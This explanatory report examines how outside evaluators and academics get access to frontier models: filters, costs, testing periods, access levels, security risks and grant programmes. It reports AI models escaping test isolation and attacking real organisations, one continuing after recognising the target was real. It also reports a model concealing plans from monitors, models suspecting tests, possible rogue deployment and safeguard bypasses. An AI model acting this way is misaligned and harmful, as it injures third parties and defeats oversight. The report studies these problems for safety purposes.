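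Researchers who study AI development have gained less. A commenter on Nardo's essay knew of no programme for lifting the filters on AI research, and the two programmes that Help Net Security describes don't cover it. Anthropic also limited how much the 5.2 models improved at certain tasks that could speed up AI development, such as designing language-model architectures. It did this during training, so the limit is in the weights that Fable and Mythos share, and no verification programme can switch it off. The early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the one on sale. Outsiders who measure the public model's ability to do AI research may therefore underestimate that of a closely related internal model.

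OpenAI has also increased monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the greater abilities of its GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to accelerate AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### Cost and missing fine-tuning

Companies charge for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written in June, twice the price of Opus, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Suppose an outside group runs a model 10,000 times on long tasks, and each run reads a million tokens and writes 100,000. The experiment would have cost $150,000 with Fable 5 in June and would cost $120,000 with Fable 5.2 now. Testing five variants would cost five times as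 much. These costs mostly stop work that needs many repetitions, such as estimating how often a rare failure occurs.

A group that only wants a research assistant can switch to whichever model does the job for less, but a group studying Claude has to pay for Claude. The price difference can be large even when list prices match. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was twenty times cheaper than Fable 5.2 on one set of professional tasks, although the two have the same list prices. Free research credits help some groups, and Nardo thinks philanthropists could cover even much higher costs if companies sold their internal models without a profit margin.

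Nardo ranks the lack of fine-tuning access last, reasoning that companies have already trained their models well for most research tasks. That may be right for research that uses a model as a tool, but it is too optimistic for research on the model itself, because fine-tuning lets a tester check whether a little extra training brings back a dangerous ability that the developer has trained the model to hide. The commenter who worried about access inside companies adds that such work also requires being able to write the beginning of the model's reply.

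Some of these techniques are becoming harder to use. In November 2026 Anthropic extended to all API accounts a feature that stops users from editing Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning. The feature is meant to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. But safety researchers also edit a model's earlier context, for example to see whether it continues a deception it appears to have started. The feature may block some of their experiments too, depending on how strict it is.

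Fine-tuning access could plausibly widen because companies have their own reasons to build tools that are safe for untrusted people to use. They increasingly need to protect against dishonest employees and hacked accounts. Once those tools exist, the commenter argues, giving access to one outsider for every five employees would add little risk. Companies would still have to accept that fine-tuning can reveal trade secrets.

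### Reasoning, retired versions and records

Even with the same model, outsiders would lack much of what insiders know about it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies may hide some or all of this text to make distillation harder. Researchers want to see the reasoning because it can reveal a plan that the answer conceals. In several of Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models, especially when the monitor could not see its reasoning, according to the system card as quoted in Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*.

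When a company retires a model that it offered only through its own servers, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it. Suppose a study finds that a model lies in 30% of test cases, and a second team finds 20% on its successor. The successor may lie less often, or the first result may have been wrong, and the second team can't tell which without the old version.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In June 2026, Fable 5 passed flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the model later passed questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. Anthropic also retrained a classifier in between. A team that put the same biology questions to "Fable 5" both times could have been comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. Researchers can record dates and notices, but they can't restore the earlier system.

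Companies could keep retired versions running for researchers, though this would take some chips and staff time. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an older proposal, goes further, suggesting that researchers get training checkpoints and special logins with deeper access than customers have. Nardo writes that companies have not been forthcoming with retired models or versions with weaker safeguards. Commenters remember OpenAI giving outsiders the base version of GPT-4 quite freely around 2023, but one believes that access to unreleased models may now need government approval.

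Usage records show what a model does when nobody is testing it, and they have become more valuable because tests have become less reliable. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The company compensates partly by reviewing transcripts of internal use, which outsiders can do only if invited. Companies can't simply publish their logs because customers' conversations are confidential, but they have more freedom with records of their own staff's work.

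Incident transcripts matter most when the model itself is unavailable. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Стандарт reports that the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Outsiders could not rerun the incident on a public model, so any independent account had to rely on records that OpenAI or Hugging Face had kept.

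### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, remove many of these obstacles. Researchers get white-box access and can keep a copy, so another team can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. No company can block the work or see it before publication. Large models still need expensive hardware.

Open-weight models are also fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best models by about four months. For some purposes the difference is already negligible. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that every model tested could, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models.

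The four-month lag probably understates how far outsiders are behind insiders, because independent tests can only compare models that people outside the company can run. If insiders get a model two months before its release, users of open-weight models are about six months behind. In the forecast for February 2029, a six-month lag is the difference between 84x and 3.3x. The lag could also grow. Anthropic says its newest defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, which would make it harder for any open-weight developer that relies on such data to keep up.

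Open-weight models work best for general questions, such as whether a new method can detect deception in large models at all. A positive result shows that the method can work, and other researchers can then test it on more models. Open-weight models are much less useful for questions about a particular company's product. Work on Kimi cannot establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports its actions honestly, whether Anthropic's classifiers stop a determined attacker, or how often Claude exceeds its instructions when Anthropic's engineers use it. Those answers depend on each company's own training, filters and working practices.

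### Why companies withhold models, and the replies

Companies have good reason to worry about misuse. In Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also says that Fable 5 can outperform experts at some complex biological tasks, which would help drug developers but might also help someone make a weapon. Few critics want companies to sell such abilities without restrictions. They usually propose giving vetted researchers more access than the public gets, and companies have partly accepted this. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which the company says it is expanding, gives verified specialists looser limits on cyber tasks.

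Limits on AI research are more controversial. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal.

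Howard is right that the limits don't slow Anthropic down. They could still slow its least careful rivals, which is what Anthropic says it wants, and removing the limits for everyone would give up that benefit. But the same filter catches people who don't intend to build a competing model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' fear that the filter would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

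An attacker who sees a refusal can adjust the prompt and try again, whereas a slightly worse answer gives much less feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers this as a likely reason for the secrecy, then asks why Anthropic didn't use the same method against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Silent safeguards also hide false alarms from the users who would report them, so Anthropic loses the complaints that have helped it improve its filters.

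Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to restrict access to their models, and the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models, and the company described the filter partly as a way to enforce those terms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager observed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that companies were already restricting models for both commercial reasons and fear of misuse, and that this made it difficult to give outsiders enough access for important safety research.

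A company concerned only with dangerous rivals would have little reason to refuse researchers who neither compete with it nor pose much risk of misuse, so how a company treats them is one way to tell the motives apart. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has opened verified access for cybersecurity and biology but, according to outsiders in mid-2026, not for AI safety research. A commenter on Nardo's essay said that Apollo Research, which exists to look for dangerous behaviour in models, lacked access to a version of Fable without the AI-research filters.

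Outsiders also make the gap harder to measure by keeping quiet about their access. A METR employee said in the same discussion that METR had made no public statement about its access except for models on which it had already published evaluations. Others suggested that discretion could protect an organisation with special access from hackers and save the developer from requests by everyone else. A critic answered that a company can refuse such requests with little trouble, and that evaluators who stay silent to spare it that trouble give up an easy way to press for better terms.

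## Levels of access for evaluators, and their risks

An evaluator that doesn't disclose its access also makes its results hard to interpret. A finding of no dangerous behaviour is weak evidence if the team spent three days sending prompts to a model, but much stronger if it spent a month with the model's weights. Casper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Later researchers have tried to describe access precisely enough for readers to interpret the results.

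### The 2024 case against black-box testing

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, developers had let outsiders do little more than query their closed models and read some background documents. Casper and colleagues described several weaknesses in this arrangement. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. A tester who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model or a separate filter produced it, which matters if an attacker can get around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. And a tester can see that changing a word changes the answer, but can't see why.

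Some of the stronger tests possible with white-box access use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Companies have lobbied against being required to give white-box access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

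Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison overstates what the tools for studying a model's internals can show, since, as they acknowledge, even developers have limited insight into how their models work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* emphasises an advantage of black-box tests, which is that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Such tests are the right way to check a claim that a product refuses certain requests, but they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the tester may not have found the way to bring it out.

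### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three Access Levels, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Querying the model, including training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning text and versions with filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, filter responses | Internal values and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct testing of filters |
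| Information | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, safeguards and their performance, assurances about internal tests | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
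| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 counts as black-box access but goes far beyond what a customer gets. At any level, more of one resource rarely makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has only black-box access may miss a hidden trigger even after studying all the training data, and full internal reports are of little use to a team with no time to read them. There are partial exceptions, such as output probabilities, which reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs and so partly make up for a short deadline.

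Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to clarify that vague word. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They treat AL1 as the minimum.

This reading is plausible, but some of its steps can be disputed. Signatories must let outsiders study the least restricted versions of a model, with its reasoning text, to monitor risks after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. A company could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret. "Best practice" is also supposed to mean practice that companies generally accept, yet few had given anyone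 20 business days. That figure comes from the code, which describes it as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models with published weights. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" because companies had already provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had given government testers details of how their filters were built, along with the scores the filters assigned.

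Others have since adopted the labels but not always the definitions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses AL1 to AL3 but places raw reasoning text and the model's standing instructions in AL2.

### What an auditor can assert

Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a second scale, AI Assurance Levels, to describe how much confidence others can place in an auditor's conclusions.

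At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. For example, they might report that, if the company described the model accurately, the version they received gave no useful help with a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's word, so they can also assess risks across the company, including those from models it uses only internally. This level is the near-term goal for the leading developers.

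AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors would take less on trust at each higher level, but only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, so a clean audit at any lower level depends partly on the company's honesty.

Deep access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could inspect every weight without learning whether employees use a more capable version, or whether the company will release the version it handed over. Wider access can support conclusions that tests of released models alone could not, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) illustrates. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly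 had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

### How many attempts are enough

Usage limits and deadlines restrict how many times an evaluator can run a test. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^50). With 500 attempts, the chance is about 99%.

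A clean result from 50 attempts is weak evidence of safety, because a behaviour that occurs in 5.8% of attempts would still go undetected in one such test out of twenty. With 500 attempts, a behaviour with a rate of about 0.6% would go undetected equally often, and that rate would mean roughly 6,000 occurrences in a million uses.

Suppose a usage cap allows 50 attempts a day and the evaluator wants to check for ten behaviours. In five working days it can make 25 attempts at each, giving a 22% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts. In 20 days it can make 100 attempts at each, and the chance rises to 63%. If it shares the cap equally with another tester, the chance after 20 days falls to 39%.

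More attempts help only if the method can produce the behaviour. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal a dangerous ability in response to ordinary prompts, but a little fine-tuning would bring it back. An evaluator using only ordinary prompts would never find the ability, whether in 50 attempts or 5 million. If it appears in 20% of attempts after fine-tuning, ten attempts on the fine-tuned model would have an 89% chance of revealing it. A bigger budget therefore can't make up for a lack of permission to fine-tune.

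A hidden trigger causes much the same problem. If one prompt in a trillion sets off the behaviour, a million random prompts have a one-in-a-million chance of including such a prompt. Tlaie and Farrell describe methods that use gradients to search for these triggers, but evaluators with only black-box access can't use them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, extra attempts only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises one.

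### How long evaluators have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it. Many companies disclose no period at all, so the list may not be representative. These are some of the clearest entries:

| Model | Evaluator | Testing period |
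|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
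| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received a first version exactly four weeks before release, but the evaluation itself took three weeks. A longer period, however, gives the developer more time to change the model, possibly so much that the findings no longer apply to the released version.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a short access period can limit an evaluation. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. It had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warned that the model's low deception rates might partly reflect its awareness that it was being tested.

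Conditions seem to have worsened in 2026. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators must "stay on their good side".

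Some costs of evaluation don't depend on the developer's terms. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Evaluators could have more time if they started during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or in the company's own tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before sale suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but does not adequately manage the risks of AI. Earlier testing would require companies to share unfinished models, which are among their most closely guarded secrets.

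### Theft, leaks and misuse

Deeper access gives an evaluator more that it could leak or steal. Output probabilities can reveal the size of a model's internal layers, which competitors would like to know. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators that work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even if nothing leaks, longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time.

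Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks systematically, in a project that Google supported. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies, and rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of threat. These are some of their ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
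|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Letting evaluators change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger that affects everyone who later uses the model. Letting them query the model or see evaluation results carries the least. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a project ends increase the risk at every level.

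The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. A "high" means that a type of access is a main route for an attack, not that an attack is likely. Querying is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already query released models, so a few dozen evaluators would add little to that risk. Companies would learn more from a rating of how much risk evaluators add beyond that already posed by customers and employees.

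Most of the incidents in the report didn't involve evaluators. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those researchers could download the weights, but an outside evaluation doesn't require that.

### METR's security incidents

METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that AI had largely written. The login check failed without warning and left the server open to the internet. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that gives access to a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

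METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use large volumes of tokens and produce odd error messages, so heavy use didn't stand out. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so METR got no bill that would have shown the use, and the key had no spending limit. However, the key worked only for public models. METR keeps keys for unreleased models behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them.

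In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models used AI agents to probe METR's public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, an independent security researcher found a flaw in a METR website that exposed unpublished test data, including some material from sensitive models that METR had put there by mistake. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. It found no evidence that the attackers had discovered the flaw or seen any sensitive information in either incident.

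This account comes from METR itself, which made minor wording changes after several AI companies read a draft. But it supports both sides of the argument about access. The barriers protected the most sensitive keys in March, while the May incident shows that an ordinary mistake can put sensitive data outside them. As an evaluator's access improves, it becomes a more attractive target and has to spend more on security. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

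### Accidents in outside cyber evaluations

The most serious known harm from outside evaluations in 2026 came from the models under test. Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block such requests, to measure what the model can do. With the filters off, the only protection is the isolation of the test environment.

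That isolation failed in an environment built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

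In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached several hundred rows of the company's data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked all of these actions.

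OpenAI (2026) reported two similar accidents. In Irregular's environment, one of its models broke into a real website. The other accident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute told the models which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the intended limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model put attack code for a known software flaw on a server that it had made reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work. The institute detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised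 actions in the institute's tests.

Hurel and colleagues had published their risk ratings two months earlier. They recognised that models might misbehave, but concentrated on people who exploit access or make mistakes with it, so the ratings don't cover a model that attacks outsiders during a test. The accidents give little reason to keep evaluations inside the companies, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. But they strongly support checking the isolation of any environment before running a capable model there without filters.

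On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring, password handling and the conditions for stopping a test, and establish clearer rules for reporting incidents. The announcement contained no finished rules. Some of these steps should place little burden on evaluators; a clear stop condition, for example, protects them as well. An approval process for each request could be a much greater burden if it uses up days of an already short testing period.

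### What the safeguards cost evaluators

A company can let evaluators study a model's internals without giving them a copy by running their analyses on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, because the weights never leave the company's servers. But evaluators can use only the methods that the company's interface supports, and they may have to wait for its engineers to add a new technique.

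On-site work gives the company more control. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and staff screening as measures that other industries use routinely. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on-site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But on-site evaluators have to travel, may be unable to use their own tools, and can't always consult the colleague who knows most about a problem. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format "but currently unfeasible". Developers have since begun to admit embedded evaluators.

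A company can also require evaluators to work on devices it manages, which makes it harder to copy files and easier to trace a leak. But the company may then be able to see every test as the evaluator writes it. That brings back the problem of the company training its model to pass known tests, and it could make evaluators reluctant to pursue a suspicion before they have evidence.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, could reduce this problem. In principle, the company could load its model into an enclave, the evaluator could load its test questions, and each would see only the results they had agreed to share. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

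Hurel and colleagues also recommend that accounts expire automatically and that evaluators destroy data when a project ends. Both measures limit what a thief could take later, but they stop evaluators from rechecking a result when new evidence appears. They also propose forbidding the kind of bulk recording that someone could use to train a copy of the model. This ban would need careful wording in contracts, because evaluators need full transcripts to support their findings.

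Vetting keeps out people who might misuse access, and Hurel and colleagues propose that each evaluator pass a security assessment first. Large organisations can afford this more easily than a university group or a three-person non-profit. If the checks take two weeks and begin only when a developer offers its model, they can also use up most of a three-week testing period. A shared security standard that several developers accept would let evaluators complete the checks once, in advance.

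## Access for academics and independent researchers

Evaluators such as METR negotiate with developers for access to models before release. University groups and independent researchers usually fill in an application form or open an ordinary account, then test models that customers already use. The developer can still stop the work by rejecting the application, closing the account when the tests look like misuse, or objecting to what the researchers want to publish.

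### What researchers said they needed

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager studied the access to models that safety research requires. They collected safety papers published since 2020 by five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture), added papers that cited them, and kept the 66 most relevant. The table shows how researchers in these papers accessed the models they studied.

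| Researchers' main affiliation | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the search started from those five organisations' papers, it probably overstates their share of safety research. It also can't reveal projects that nobody started. To learn about those, Bucknall interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One explained that you can't study how models respond to fine-tuning without a practical way to fine-tune one, and the largest published models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Seven people are a small sample, but their answers are more direct evidence of deterrence than the studies of dead scientists, because Bucknall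 asked the researchers why they had stayed away.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one published study, the author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback. The author later learned from several sources that the model had not had that training.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers working on relevant projects. It would add five things to an ordinary API:

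- information about a model's size, training data and fine-tuning, and about which version is answering
- output probabilities, and control over how the model picks its words
- stable versions that remain available after newer models appear
- fine-tuning, with details of the method the company uses
- "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

A company could also allow some research on a model's internals without revealing them. For example, a researcher could have the company's server switch off part of the model and return only the model's new answers, to see how they change.

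A year later, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. Four of the developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) subsidised researchers' use of their APIs. Many of the APIs allowed fine-tuning, but researchers often couldn't access model families, base versions or the filters around a model. Harrington and Vermeulen worried that developers who run their own access programmes can favour research that suits their priorities or poses little commercial threat. They recommended that an independent body eventually manage access.

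### Applying and being selected

OpenAI and Anthropic still offered small grants of API credits in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to an academic institution, a research organisation or a non-profit that does research. OpenAI checks that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits its priorities. As of August 2026, those priorities included fairness, effects on society and misuse as well as alignment, and OpenAI was especially interested in researchers with little money. By 14 September, *OpenAI for Startups*, a third-party guide to start-up offers, listed the researcher programme as closed, though OpenAI does not appear to have announced this.

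Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a narrower scheme, for safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. It doesn't mention any requirement for institutional affiliation, which makes the scheme more open to people working alone.

| Terms | OpenAI (August 2026) | Anthropic (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more |
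| Models | Any publicly available model | Standard public models |
| Review | Every three months | Every month |
| Exemption from usage rules | No | No |

Under OpenAI's schedule, a researcher who applies in early April, just after a review, waits until June for the next review and then another four to six weeks for the credits. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a researcher could design a study around one model and receive the credits after its successor came out. OpenAI also won't transfer credits when a researcher moves to another university.

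Anthropic is quicker but receives thousands of applications a month. It does not reply to applicants it rejects or explain its decisions, so they can't tell whether to change the topic, improve the proposal or give up. Outsiders also can't check whether the company favours particular subjects or institutions.

The $1,000 in credits is enough for a decent questionnaire study, but not for measuring rare failures in AI agents. At the price of Fable 5.2, it would pay for more than 40,000 short questions, each with 500 tokens in and 500 out. But the long tasks in the earlier cost example cost $12 each, so the same grant would cover 83. In 83 attempts, a researcher would have only a 57% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts.

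Both companies offer much more to scientists in general. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free use of its frontier models for 10,000 researchers at selected universities, rising to 100,000 through 2027. The offer covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. A month later, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Anthropic also gives API credits through its AI for Science programme, worth up to $20,000 a month according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. In October, Anthropic announced an expansion of the programme with 20 partners, including foundations and research institutions (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*,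 2026).

These programmes mainly help people use a model as a research tool. A safety researcher at an eligible university might get a good assistant this way, but a chat subscription is poorly suited to running thousands of automated tests. The difference in scale may reflect that there are far more scientists than safety researchers. It also has a commercial reason, since a discovery made with Claude is usually better publicity than a newly found flaw in it.

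The most recent comparison of the other large developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* (July 2025), found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, but the institute listed no credit scheme at the company. Meta had published the weights of its best model at the time, which gave researchers deeper access than any credit programme and required no application. Google and xAI had published weights only for weaker models. Published weights make up for the lack of a programme only while a company keeps releasing them for its strongest model.

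### Permission to go beyond the public model

Even when a researcher receives credits, the public model may refuse the questions the study depends on. Anthropic's programme doesn't include fine-tuning through its API or access to unreleased models, which the company reserves for a few pre-release testing partners. In special cases, Anthropic lets people use certain retired models at the normal price, through a separate form. This partly addresses the complaint that experiments can't be repeated once a model is retired.

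Some users can get models without the filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic vets each user individually, considering whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how well it protects information. Access has also depended on nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only selected US organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

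Knowing someone at Anthropic helps researchers get access. A researcher who already works closely with an employee can ask that employee to request an exemption from the usage policy. By July 2025 Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, the same access as an employee, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2024 Anthropic also started a fellowship that paid 10 to 15 people to do safety research with company mentors for six months. Fellows are well placed to form working relationships with employees.

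A company has good reason to trust people whose work it has seen, but choosing researchers this way favours those who share its interests, much as NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work they had cited. A capable newcomer from another discipline, or someone who has publicly criticised the company, is less likely to know someone who works there.

### Testing under rules written for customers

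Safety researchers often break a company's rules on purpose. To find out whether a model will help a stalker, a researcher has to ask for that help, probably in hundreds of ways. To the company, these requests look the same as those of a stalker trying to get past the safeguards.

Harrington and Vermeulen, citing earlier work by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its system would reproduce copyrighted material. Suspensions seemed fairly rare, but one in the middle of a study can prevent researchers from collecting the remaining results, and the risk alone may lead a cautious researcher to choose a milder test.

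In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic still applied their usage policies to the researchers they funded. OpenAI lets suspended researchers appeal. Anthropic acts when more than a set share of an organisation's prompts break its rules, which is a problem for a team whose project consists entirely of such prompts. It directs people who study jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

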